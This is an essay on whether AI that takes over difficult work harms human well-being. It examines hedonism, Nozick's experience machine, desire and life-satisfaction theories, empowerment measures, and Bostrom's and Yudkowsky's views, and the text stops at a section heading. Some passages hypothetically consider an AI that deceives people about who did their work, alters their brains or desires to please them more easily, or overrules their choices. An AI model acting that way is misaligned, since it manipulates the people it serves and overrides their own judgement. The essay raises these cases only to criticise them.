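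An honest AI would find it hard to give someone the pride of building a boat without the difficulty, because people feel that pride only if they believe they built the boat. An AI could instead deceive her about who did the work, or alter her brain so that she felt proud anyway. A hedonist wouldn't object in principle to either method, as long as the rest of the person's life didn't suffer. But where these methods are impossible or too risky, an AI that aimed at pleasure would often leave difficulty in place, or look for the amount each person most enjoys.

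Maximizing pleasure and maximizing empowerment can therefore require opposite choices. The lift adds nearly one bit to the climber's power even if she finds the ride dull. A hedonist would compare how she feels over a year with the lift and a year without it, and would remove the lift if she was happier without it.

An AI can also spoil a pleasure just by existing. Tasioulas (2024), in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, expects that people who keep their jobs only because society has restricted AI may be troubled by a sense that their work is pointless, since they will know that a machine could do it just as well and more efficiently. Karlan's comparison with the fighter jet may show that their achievement is intact, but a hedonist would still consider them worse off if they feel miserable about their work.

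Hedonists can also accept many ordinary warnings about taking the easy way. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* contrasts instant gratification with ways of dealing with hardship that have more lasting and fulfilling results. If that is right, the harder way may bring more pleasure in the long run.

### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the standard objection to hedonism in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, when she is actually floating in a tank. She picks her experiences in advance and, once inside, doesn't know that they come from a machine. Others can connect too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, and concluded that something matters to them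 besides how their lives feel.

Nozick suggested three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. The wish to do things bears most directly on difficulty, because the machine can supply as much apparent difficulty as a person likes, but she never actually struggles with anything. This is true even in Nozick's 1989 version, which adds a random device so that she needn't know in advance how her apparent struggles will turn out.

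In the same later text, Nozick argued that people care about the order in which happiness comes. Most would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total were the same, and would give up some of the total to have it. An AI that gave a woman of twenty everything she would otherwise have worked towards until she was sixty might make her happier in every year but leave her happiness no room to grow. If she minds that, she cares about something other than the total, so she isn't a simple hedonist.

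### Would people leave the machine?

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real. In 2010 he tested this by having American students read that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake. According to the passage quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), anything unpleasant they remembered, like a long queue for concert tickets, had only prepared them for a greater pleasure. They could stay and forget having been told, or go back to their real lives. One group read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

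Only half of the second group chose Monaco, even though it was both real and pleasant. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, nearly all of that group should have chosen it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, blames status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He notes that people value a gain only about half as much as they value avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment he cites, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about a tenth of them agreed to swap when offered the chance.

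De Brigard's stories have the same problem in reverse, since staying in the machine is now the familiar choice. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked students to choose between reality and a machine for a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in each and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) went back to asking people about their own lives, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

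| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's original machine (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or return to prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or return to Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, far happier in the machine (Weijers) | about 80 | 55% |
| For Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Enter an updated machine (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
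| The same, with family and friends already in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

Status quo bias seems real, but it can't explain everything. De Brigard's students cared a great deal about which life they would return to, and Rowland infers that many people value both pleasure and reality, but pleasure more. Weijers concludes only that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. The rise from 42 to 68 per cent also suggests that some apparent attachment to reality is attachment to particular people.

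Rowland's result looks like the best evidence that reality matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* raises two objections to it. First, Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Second, even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true should choose the real life, because it might be better and they give up nothing by choosing it. Rowland did ask people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. This answers the first objection fairly well, but not the second.

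None of these studies asked about a life without difficulty. In Weijers's stories, people in the machine still feel that they are striving for their goals, and sometimes feel grief. An earlier version of the Boris story came closer, because people in the machine really made their own decisions and faced tough situations. About 60 per cent of participants chose the machine for Boris in that version, compared with 55 per cent in a later version where people only seemed to do these things. The two groups came from different years and the gap is small enough to be chance, so this is very weak evidence that people care whether a struggle is real.

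People like a machine much less if it offers pleasure without even the appearance of striving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 study in which Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future where every sentient being receives constant, drug-like pleasure and has no simulated world to act in. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future to aim for. Some of the other students may have found the idea disgusting for reasons unrelated to challenge.

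Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them the pleasure and left them in contact with the world. According to the website Societas, 89 per cent would take a pill that made them function better. This last offer is the closest to empowerment, which gives supporters of empowerment some encouragement. But someone who takes the pill still does things herself rather than having them done for her.

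There is also evidence that ordinary judgements are closer to the subjective views than Nozick's argument suggests. Kneer and Haybron (2024) found in *Happiness and well-being* that when people judge whether someone is "happy", is "doing well" or has a "good life", that person's state of mind affects the judgement far more than outward circumstances do.

Status quo bias may also affect people who recoil from a life without challenge, because they are comparing it with the only kind of life they know. One could reverse the case and ask whether people who had always had an AI do everything for them would give it up in order to struggle. Most would probably not want to start washing clothes by hand. It is much harder to guess whether they would want to write novels or bring up children themselves.

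### Three people who want a novel

*Desire fulfilment theory* explains that desire theories avoid Nozick's experience machine objection because they make well-being depend on whether the world is the way the person wants it to be. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants if a machine only gives her the experience of writing one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a minority of people do want to enter the machine, and the theory implies that they would be better off inside.

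Whether an AI that writes novels makes someone's life better also depends on what that person wants. Anna wants there to be a good novel about the seaside hotel her grandmother ran. Ben, who grew up next door, wants to have written one. Clara wants both. If an AI writes an excellent novel about the hotel overnight, it satisfies Anna's desire but not Ben's, and only one of Clara's two.

Anna never cared who wrote the book, so she gets everything she wanted, and a desire theorist has no reason to think that she has lost anything. Ben gets nothing from the AI's book, however good it is, but he can still write his own. The theory counts his success as a benefit even if other people find the project silly now that machines write novels. Keller (2004) similarly argues in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* that reaching any goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is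 crazy or self-destructive.

Clara asks the AI for the book and has it by breakfast. Suppose her desire that the novel should exist has a strength of 10, and her desire to be the one who writes it has a strength of 6. The AI's book is worth 10 to her. Writing it herself would be worth 16 if she finished, so trying is the better choice only if her chance of finishing is above 10/16, or about 63 per cent. If her chance is 30 per cent, the expected value of trying is only 4.8, and by this calculation she was right to ask the AI. She has still given up something she wanted, because any novel she writes about the hotel later will not be the first.

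Nozick also imagined a machine for Anna's case, the *result machine*, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If Ben used it, it would print the novel he would have written, word for word, but he would not have written it. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

*The Experience Machine*, from the University of Notre Dame philosophy course God and the Good Life, describes a result machine that works together with the tank. It brings about whatever would have followed from the actions the person experiences inside. Ben would feel himself write for two years, bad days included, and real people would buy and read the book. A hedonist would have no objection, and Anna would be content. Whether Ben gets what he wants depends on where the sentences come from. If he thinks them up in the tank and the machine only types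 them, he has written a novel, much as if he had dictated it. If the machine also supplies his thoughts, he hasn't written it, although he will never find out.

So on a desire theory, the same machine gives Anna everything she wants and Ben nothing he wants, only because their desires differ. Nozick, however, thought that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. He could therefore say that Anna, too, would lack something important if machines produced everything she cared about.

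An empowerment maximiser offers the book to all three without distinguishing between them, just as it would build the climber a lift. It has little reason to withhold the offer from Clara, even if the offer makes her less likely to finish a book of her own.

### Desires that are mistaken, weak or shrinking

Ben has never written a novel, so he may be imagining the launch party and not the repeated rewriting. To handle such cases, many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were better informed, which could change the verdict in either direction. Ben might give up the idea if he knew what the work was like, and Clara might turn the AI down if she knew how little the breakfast book would mean to her.

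*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* calls such ideal desires the *deus ex machina* of the literature, which philosophers drag in to solve whatever objection comes up. It adds that a fully informed person could still come to want different things for their own sake. Information about AI is also unlikely to make people agree. Two people could know exactly what it is like to write a novel and what it is like to receive one, and still disagree about which they prefer.

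Weakness of will is a different problem. Suppose Clara is well informed and has decided that she would much rather write the book herself, but every evening she gets stuck and lets the AI finish the chapter. She keeps getting what she wants most if desires are measured by what people choose, but under a theory that counts what she would choose when calm, the AI is making her life worse.

Raibley's view in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) suits Clara's case better. He holds that it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships they strongly and stably identify with, and that a good life must be active and engaged. On this view, her lasting wish to be a writer counts for more than a tired wish to get the chapter finished. The view is still subjective, because someone who never identified with writing loses nothing by leaving it to the AI. But a person whose values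 are all about doing things could lose a great deal.

After some years of this, Clara may stop wanting to write at all. Philosophers call a desire adaptive if it has changed to fit what is available, as when Aesop's fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. They usually worry about people who have learned to want little because they could get little. Clara's case is nearly the opposite, because a finished book is always available to her. She could still write, but her desire to do so would have faded because so little is left for her to do.

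If a theory counts only Clara's present desires, this is not a loss, since she now has everything she wants. Counting her old desires doesn't work well either. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* considers someone who will want poetry for the rest of his life, and argues that giving him pushpin, a children's game, forever instead would not make him better off. If later desires count for more in his case, it seems they should in Clara's. People also often outgrow ambitions without harm, such as a childhood wish to become an astronaut.

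How the desire disappeared may matter. If Clara tried writing, thought about it and decided she would rather garden, her change of mind seems harmless. If she never noticed the desire fading, or if the AI encouraged the change because it made her easier to please, her contentment is weaker evidence that she is doing well. Philosophers have imagined an extreme case, a "desire machine" that alters a person's desires to match the world without changing the world itself. An AI that aimed only to satisfy people's desires would have a reason to alter them in the same way.

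But the wish for difficulty may itself be adaptive. Tasioulas quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1930 about a future without jobs that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". For most of history, people had to toil whether they liked it or not, and they may well have learned to admire it. If Clara's loss of interest in writing is suspect because circumstances shaped it, so is Ben's determination. A desire theorist needs some further reason to dismiss one and trust the other, for example that Ben has tried living without challenge and disliked it.

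### Satisfied by whose standard?

On a life-satisfaction theory, an AI that removes difficulty makes a person worse off if it leads her to judge that her life is going less well. Such an AI may make her less satisfied if she measures her life by what she has accomplished, but more satisfied if she measures it by her children's health and a pleasant house. But people can also be satisfied because they are deceived or have been taught to expect little.

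The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to exclude such cases. He counts a person's satisfaction with her life as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if she would still be satisfied after learning more about her life. It is autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards, not ones that result from manipulation or from conditioning she has had no chance to question.

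Suppose a woman is very satisfied with her life, largely because she has published a novel, but her AI editor secretly rewrote most of it. If she would think less of her life if she learned this, her satisfaction isn't informed, and Sumner wouldn't accept it as an accurate measure of her welfare. If she wouldn't mind because she thinks the book is better for it, the deception makes no difference to her welfare. Requiring satisfaction to be informed therefore gives weight to having done things yourself only for people who care about it. It gives no reason to object to an AI that openly does all the work for people who are glad of it.

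Autonomy is harder to judge. Imagine people who have had an AI's help with everything since they learned to talk. It has never lied to them, but it has always praised good results and never persistence. At thirty they judge their lives by how smoothly things go, and they are very satisfied. Sumner can't object merely because something else shaped their standards, since parents, schools and religions shape everyone's. It seems to matter more whether they could come to reject these standards: whether they have tried anything hard, know people who live differently, and can think the question through without asking the AI for the answer.

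If they fail Sumner's test, their satisfaction doesn't show how well they are doing. Their lives may still be going well, and struggle might not improve them. To find out, somebody would have to establish how they would judge their lives without the AI's influence. There may be no single answer, because something else would have influenced them instead. The test would also count against an AI that had taught people to love hardship so that they would be content with hard lives.

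An AI that aimed to raise people's satisfaction might do so much more easily by lowering their standards than by improving their lives. Someone who rates her life six out of ten could come to rate it eight if the AI persuaded her to expect less, even if nothing else changed.

Empowerment has an advantage here. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability depends on whether a person would reach a goal if she pursued it, so an AI that maximises it doesn't gain by talking her out of the goal. If everyone in Clara's town lost interest in writing, the formula would still count their ability to write, provided that the designer had included it among the possible goals. This is probably the best reply supporters of empowerment have to worries about shrunken desires. But for the same reason, the formula also counts goals that nobody has ever had. A woman who is certain to reach whichever of 16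 outcomes she pursues has 4 bits of power even if she cares about none of them, while her sister, who can reach only two outcomes but wants both and would be delighted with either, has 1 bit.

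## Whether it is enough that difficulty stays optional

If an AI gave the second sister fourteen more outcomes, she could ignore them and still enjoy the two she wants. Supporters of empowerment can make a similar argument to people who value difficulty. A lift up a mountain doesn't remove the path, and an AI that writes novels doesn't stop anyone from writing their own. People can still do things the hard way if they want to, so it is hard to see who has lost anything.

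### The case for leaving it to each person

Sen's distinction between capability and functioning makes this argument more exact. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt his notation to AI systems. Slightly simplified, a person's functionings *b*, meaning what she does and is, are

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

Here *x* stands for her resources, which may include an AI, *s* for the relevant conditions of her society, *c* for her own characteristics, such as strength and skill, and *f* for the use she makes of it all. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* she could bring about with the resources and uses open to her. If an AI adds a resource and changes nothing else, everything in *Q* stays there, so her freedom can grow but can't shrink. London and Heidari treat *s* and *c* as constants. Much of the case against optional difficulty depends on the suspicion that a powerful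 AI would change them.

Sen also gives a reason to think that an easy option can improve a hard one. A monk who fasts and a man who starves in a famine may eat equally little, but the monk could eat more. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen says that fasting is more than starving, because it means choosing to starve when one has other options. Without food available to him, the monk would not be fasting. Similarly, once there is a road over a mountain pass, the people who still walk across do so because they want to, rather than because they need to reach the next valley.

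The philosopher Bernard Suits found the same structure in games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. A machine that put balls in holes would not harm the game, because golfers can already do that by hand. Suits thought that people who had everything they needed would spend their lives playing games.

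Thomas Hurka explains in "Games and the Good" (2006) why that might be a good way to live. A game's rules make its goal hard to reach, and Hurka thinks that achieving something difficult is good in itself. He also thinks it is good to love an activity for what makes it good, as players do when they accept the rules because they make the game hard. But he disagrees with Suits that playing games is the highest good, because a difficult activity can also have a worthwhile goal. On this view, finding a cure for malaria is better than winning an equally difficult game. If machines reach all the valuable goals first, games will preserve only part of what people now get from hard work.

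Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is less worried about this. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his view that it is "very likely a mistake" to think a task is meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, which doesn't seem to bother them much, and that they greatly enjoy activities that produce no economic value. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that people can find purpose over very long periods in stories and projects they love, but that society must first break the link between economic value and self-worth, and may handle this badly.

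Amodei is right that people don't need to be the best. But a surgeon of average skill still has patients because the best surgeon in the world can operate on only one person at a time. If the best surgeon is a program that any hospital can copy, nobody needs the average one. Amodei partly grants this, saying that people can contribute through comparative advantage today but that this logic starts to break down once AI is thousands of times more productive. His argument therefore works better for hobbies than for professions.

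### When help is always at hand

Sen's example can also be used against the defence. If a fast differs from starvation because the person could have eaten, then what someone is doing depends partly on their other options, and adding an option can turn an old activity into a different one. Sen calls functionings described this way "refined". Once the lift opens, the climber can only climb the mountain while declining the lift, which may not be what she wanted.

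Lederman accepts Suits's account but prefers the name "artificial projects" to "games", which he finds misleading because the definition also covers activities that few people would call games. He thinks these projects could give people much of their purpose in a world where no one needs to work. His examples include learning a piano piece, training for a marathon, and flying to Antarctica to "ski the last degree", the final stretch to the South Pole. He also includes the expeditions of Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the Pole in 1911 and 1912.

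Scott doesn't fit the definition very well. Nobody needed him to go to the Pole, so the expedition was unnecessary in that sense. But he didn't turn down an easier way for the sake of the challenge. He had hoped that motor sledges would help, and he and his men hauled their own sledges after the motors failed. He also died on the way back, whereas a plane can usually come for a tourist who breaks a leg. The tourist's trip is a real achievement, and Scott's hardship was nothing to envy, but someone who wants to do what Scott did can't do it by booking the trip.

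Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is largely about this difference. Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement takes no effort. Tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and an AI could edit a new language directly into their brains. Going to the gym would then be as unnecessary as carrying water home from a well when there is a tap in the kitchen.

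In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People who lost these necessities could give themselves *artificial purposes*, as golfers do. The goal itself would have to limit the permitted means, since otherwise they could just ask the AI to achieve it. He accepts that some people will find such purposes fake and want *natural* ones, which exist without anyone making up a goal.

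Bostrom's solution is that people can need things from each other that no machine can supply. If Ann cares about what Bill wants, and Bill wants Ann to do something herself, she has a natural purpose that she can't delegate. Bostrom admits that this version is a bit hokey. Scott Alexander, in his review of *Deep Utopia*, calls it a little gimmicky and imagines someone pledging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. Everyday cases are more convincing. The podcast's host mentions a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Bostrom adds that some traditions continue only if people take part themselves, because having robots perform the rituals would not count as continuing the tradition.

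These are real reasons for people to do things themselves, but they are not always reasons to do something difficult. The couple want their friend's own words, and they would be just as happy if he found them easily. Such reasons favor difficulty only when the effort itself means something to the other person, as it might if a man spent a year learning his wife's first language.

Danger is harder to preserve. Alexander is most enthusiastic about Bostrom's passing suggestion of "utopia-free zones" where no machine comes to the rescue. But a climber who falls into a crevasse there might regret her choice and call for help. A safe word would remove most of the danger, while without one, an AI that could easily save her would have to ignore her pleas and let her die.

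Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the trained climber had 1.49 bits of power with the lift. If the AI also counts "climbed where no rescue was possible" as a goal, and she would achieve it eight times in ten, a rescue-free zone raises her power to log₂ (2.81 + 0.64) = 1.79 bits, so the AI has a reason to set one up. Once she falls, however, it has a much stronger reason to save her, because death would take away all her power. She can climb without the possibility of rescue only if the AI binds itself in advance to act against its own objective at that moment. Heitzig and Potham's result about commitments, mentioned earlier, doesn't cover this case, because it concerns promises to do what the AI would do anyway.

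An AI can also take away what is at stake without rescuing anyone. In Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize*, an AI's goal is for a person to end up with at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. On one view she has earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but on another her work made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that gave her a million dollars at the start and then left her alone would help her more but interfere less, because every dollar she earned would be an extra dollar. One commenter thought it clearer to say that what matters is what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard.

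Empowerment measures handle this case well. If the AI always tops her up to a million, earning less than that doesn't change her final wealth, so her influence over it is zero bits. If the AI gives her a flat million and she can earn up to another million, counted in steps of a thousand dollars, she can reach about a thousand different totals, which gives her about 10 bits of influence. An empowerment maximiser would therefore choose the flat gift. It has a reason to avoid help that makes people's choices irrelevant, but no reason to avoid help that only makes success easier.

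Knowledge can spoil a challenge too, even if nobody accepts any help. Alexander imagines a future in which a computer can calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in two years. She would still have to do the training, but the competition would be about who followed the programme most closely. She could refuse to look at the forecast, but that only helps if her rivals and the crowd don't look either.

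Suits himself had doubts. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, the main character has a vision in which the people of Utopia discover that they have only been playing games, and many decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They start to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-built ones, and that solved problems need solving again. The story is not evidence, but it suggests that Suits thought many people would want to believe their efforts were necessary.

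### The easy way as a temptation

Clara wants to write her own novel but lets the AI finish a chapter whenever she gets stuck. She could still do the hard part herself, but she doesn't. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that having more options can make human beings worse off, even though an ideally rational person could ignore the bad ones. Even a perfectly sensible person with limited time has to spend some of it comparing options, and real people are also tempted by the bad ones.

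Yudkowsky's main example is a computer game with a long, difficult route to the goal and a side corridor that bypasses every enemy. The corridor also provides all the items and experience the player would have earned on the difficult route, and it is always visible at the edge of the screen. He thinks the corridor would make the game less fun even for someone who never used it. He also imagines a Devil who makes a man miserable just by offering him things he always refuses.

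Two commenters recognised this from actual games. One plays *Skyrim*, which lets players change the difficulty at any time. This commenter feels tempted to lower it after every hard battle but still finds the harder setting more satisfying overall. The other complained that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get past almost every obstacle by crawling through the ventilation system.

The essay's argument has less experimental support than the essay implies. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or never saw one. The idea behind it, that self-control runs out with use, has since become doubtful. In 2016, 23 laboratories that tested it together found almost no effect. Yudkowsky also cites the psychologist Barry Schwartz, who argues that more choice often makes people less satisfied. In one of Schwartz's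 studies, reported in Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice*, students who always looked for the best option found jobs with starting salaries 20 per cent higher than other students' but liked the jobs less. However, perfectionistic students may be hard to please however many jobs they can choose from. Another commenter on the essay cited research that found no significant effect of extra options on satisfaction.

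None of these studies looks at people who are offered an easy way to do something they would rather do the hard way. Ordinary weakness of will is better evidence for that case, and hardly anyone doubts that it exists. *Free to Optimize* gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. They could still do plenty for themselves, but for some of them the remaining motives aren't strong enough. In London and Heidari's notation, the money was supposed to change only *x*, but it also changed *c*. Yudkowsky considers letting an AI pretend that it won't help, so that people keep trying, but rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do.

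Precommitment is a better solution. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Clara could tell her AI on Sunday not to write any of her chapters until she has finished a draft. If she had to wait a week to cancel the instruction, she couldn't give in on a bad evening but could still change her mind.

Such locks would raise a person's score on a good empowerment measure. Goal-attainment capability depends on how she would actually behave if she had a goal, including whether she would give in. Suppose the trained climber would otherwise reach the summit on foot nine times in ten, but on half of those occasions she gives in halfway up and takes the lift. Her capability for "climbed" is then 0.45, and her power is log₂ (1 + 1 + 0.45²) = 1.14 bits. If the AI lets her lock the lift before she sets out, her capability returns to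 0.9 and her power to 1.49 bits. The AI therefore gains by offering the lock, provided it counts climbing as a separate goal. It wouldn't remove the lift altogether, since that would leave her with only 0.86 bits.

This answers much of the objection, but it relies on an AI that knows where people are weak, and such an AI might overrule them. Readers of *Harmful Options* argued about this. One asked whom people would trust to remove their choices. Another thought that adults should hardly ever take options away from other adults who haven't agreed to be guided, but that parents are an exception because they know so much more than their children. That exception is worrying because a very capable AI would know more than everyone, so the same reasoning could justify it in removing adults' options. It seems safer if the AI only offers people ways to lock away their own options and lets them decide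 whether to use them.

Offers can be harmful even when people are free to refuse them. Amodei worries that people could end up letting an AI watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say at all times. He thinks such a life might be good in a way, but would lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment. He lists this among the things that could go wrong through nominally consensual transactions, so it could happen to people who agreed to every step.

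### When everyone else takes the lift

A lock doesn't protect people from others' expectations. Gerald Dworkin argues in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) that once people have an option, others hold them responsible for whether they use it. For example, the parents of a child with a genetic disease could expect sympathy before there were prenatal tests, but afterwards some people would ask why they hadn't taken the test.

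David Velleman points out in "Against the Right to Die" (1992) that someone who has been invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent by default. He feared that patients given the option of euthanasia might feel they had to justify staying alive. AI can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Once a program can write a teacher's reports, a teacher who still writes her own may have to explain why she is so slow.

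Where people compete, those who decline help may lose their place. Alexander mentions cyclists who enter the Tour de France without steroids. Or suppose ten translators share a market, and each has three goals: to have a quiet day off, to make a living from translation by any means, and to make a living from translations that are entirely her own. She can always have the day off. The other figures are invented, and the table's last column shows her power by Heitzig and Potham's formula.

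| Who can use the AI | *C* for making a living by any means | *C* for making a living from her own work | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.19 bits |
| Only she can | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 bits |
| All ten | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 bits |
| The other nine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 bits |

Access to the AI gives a translator more power whether or not the others have it. An AI that considers one person at a time will therefore help all ten translators, and leave each of them with less power than when nobody had any help. Refusing the AI doesn't protect a translator, because her chance of making a living from her own work depends on what the other nine do, which in London and Heidari's terms is a change in *s*.

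The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Lederman points out that the ancient Greeks ran footraces at the Olympics long after they had tamed the horse. They could do so because the rules barred horses from those races. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options exist only where a society supports them. Monogamy, for instance, requires a culture that recognises it. Someone who practises a hard craft may also need colleagues to learn from and customers who can recognise skilled work. To keep the craft going, they may have to persuade other people to give up an easier option.

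An AI that considered all ten translators together could see what they stood to lose and suggest such a rule. But a rule against machine translation would also affect their customers, who may want to read a letter from a hospital in a language they don't know. Customers far outnumber translators, and some have very little power, so an AI that maximised everybody's power would probably side with the customers.

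Customers might choose human work anyway. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some paid tasks will survive because people prefer a process that isn't automated, or believe that a moral judgement needs a human being. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that people may want some services from humans, such as those of priests, prostitutes and politicians. Literary translators may keep paid work for similar reasons, but people seem less likely to pay extra for hospital letters that somebody struggled over.

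### Trivial choices and desperate ones

Raz also uses two examples to show which choices a person needs. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole where he will spend the rest of his life. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can only decide whether to eat now or later, sleep now or later, or scratch his left ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive, and never has a moment to think about anything else. Raz says neither is autonomous, because a person who runs her own life needs a variety of options, some trivial and some with lasting consequences.

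The Hounded Woman is a problem for the view that necessary difficulty is enough for a good life. Her task uses all her abilities, it isn't artificial, and the stakes are as high as they can be. An empowerment maximiser would get rid of the animal, and it would be right to do so.

The Man in the Pit is a problem for empowerment because measures of it don't distinguish important options from trivial ones. Any sensible measure does give him a low score, since people outside the pit can scratch their ears too and do much more. But suppose a woman has the final say on whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, and can also choose among 1,024 wallpapers for her bedroom. She can bring about 2,048 combinations, which gives her 11 bits. If the AI takes over the decision about the valley and offers her twice as many wallpapers, she still has 11 bits. By continuing in this way, the AI could take every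 serious decision away from her without lowering her score.

People in Bostrom's utopia would be far better off than the man in the pit, since they could fall in love, raise children and spend decades on an art. But they might have no option that matters much to anyone else. Hammerton connects this to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines produce all the value, nobody's life would meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds it plausible that this is enough, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend his view against its rivals or explain how to weigh pleasure against a lack of meaning.

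Bostrom also thinks people may be overlooking subtler values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. Hunger and injustice may hide these reasons for acting as sunlight hides the stars, and solving those urgent problems would reveal them. Lederman suggests something similar when he says that no machine can take over the work of becoming oneself.

People disagree about whether this would be enough. One reader of Lederman's essay thought it hopeless to expect most people to find meaning without goals beyond games, and called the idea sheltered. Lederman answered that academics are often more narrowly attached to their work than other people. Another reader, retired for more than four years, spent his time on films, books and video games, and was happy without looking for any meaning in life. His case shows that such a life can suit somebody, although he presumably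 had a working life behind him.

An empowerment measure could give more weight to serious options. London and Heidari already restrict their model to functionings that are relevant to some plausible life plan, and they criticise an earlier definition of assistance because a machine could satisfy it by helping with trivial goals. With suitable weights, no number of choices about wallpaper could make up for the woman losing her say over the valley. But somebody has to decide that valleys matter more than wallpaper, and how much more. The measure would then depend on a judgement about what is worth doing, which its supporters had hoped to avoid.

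### Goods that need the easy way to be missing

When a village doctor saves a child's life, she does something the child needed her to do. If an AI could have treated the child just as well, she may have worked as hard and cared as much, but the child didn't need her. She can't become needed again by declining to use the AI, because that choice belongs to the child's parents. The AI could make her needed again only by withholding treatment from patients, which hardly anyone would want. People should therefore accept this loss, as Lederman does, but it is still a loss, and giving the doctor more options doesn't repair it.

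She might move to a community that has given up AI. Alexander wonders whether a utopia would have its own Amish, who farm by hand and go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. Her neighbours there would need a doctor, but if they could leave for a modern hospital at any time, they would need her only because they had all agreed not to go. If they couldn't leave, the community would be keeping sick people from a cure, including children who had never agreed to live that way.

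Mysteries are another example. Bostrom suggests in the interview with Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some questions for later, because ignorance could become as scarce as a rare champagne. But a person can't save an unsolved problem the way she can save a bottle, because anyone else working on it can ask the AI for the answer. The others can still avoid reading the solution, but they can no longer discover something nobody knew.

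Yudkowsky's proposal at the end of *Free to Optimize* is the most direct attempt to protect goods of this kind. He notes that people don't pray to gravity to make an exception for their aeroplanes. They learn how it works and use it, because they know it doesn't adapt itself to individuals. A powerful AI could therefore improve the rules of the world, keep them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise not intervene. Nobody would have to resist an easy option or fall behind for refusing it, because people couldn't ask the AI for help. One commenter doubted this could work because rules that made life kinder might have to be so complicated that following them required an intelligence of their own.

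An empowerment maximiser would have some reason to favour such a world, because people can reach more goals when they can predict what will happen. But each time someone asked for help, it would have a reason to make an exception, since getting help on request also lets people reach more goals. It would refuse only if the goals it counted included "living in a world where nobody can ask" and that goal outweighed everything people might ask for. To set that goal's weight, its designers would need to know how much people value doing without help.

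## What happens when machines take over the effort

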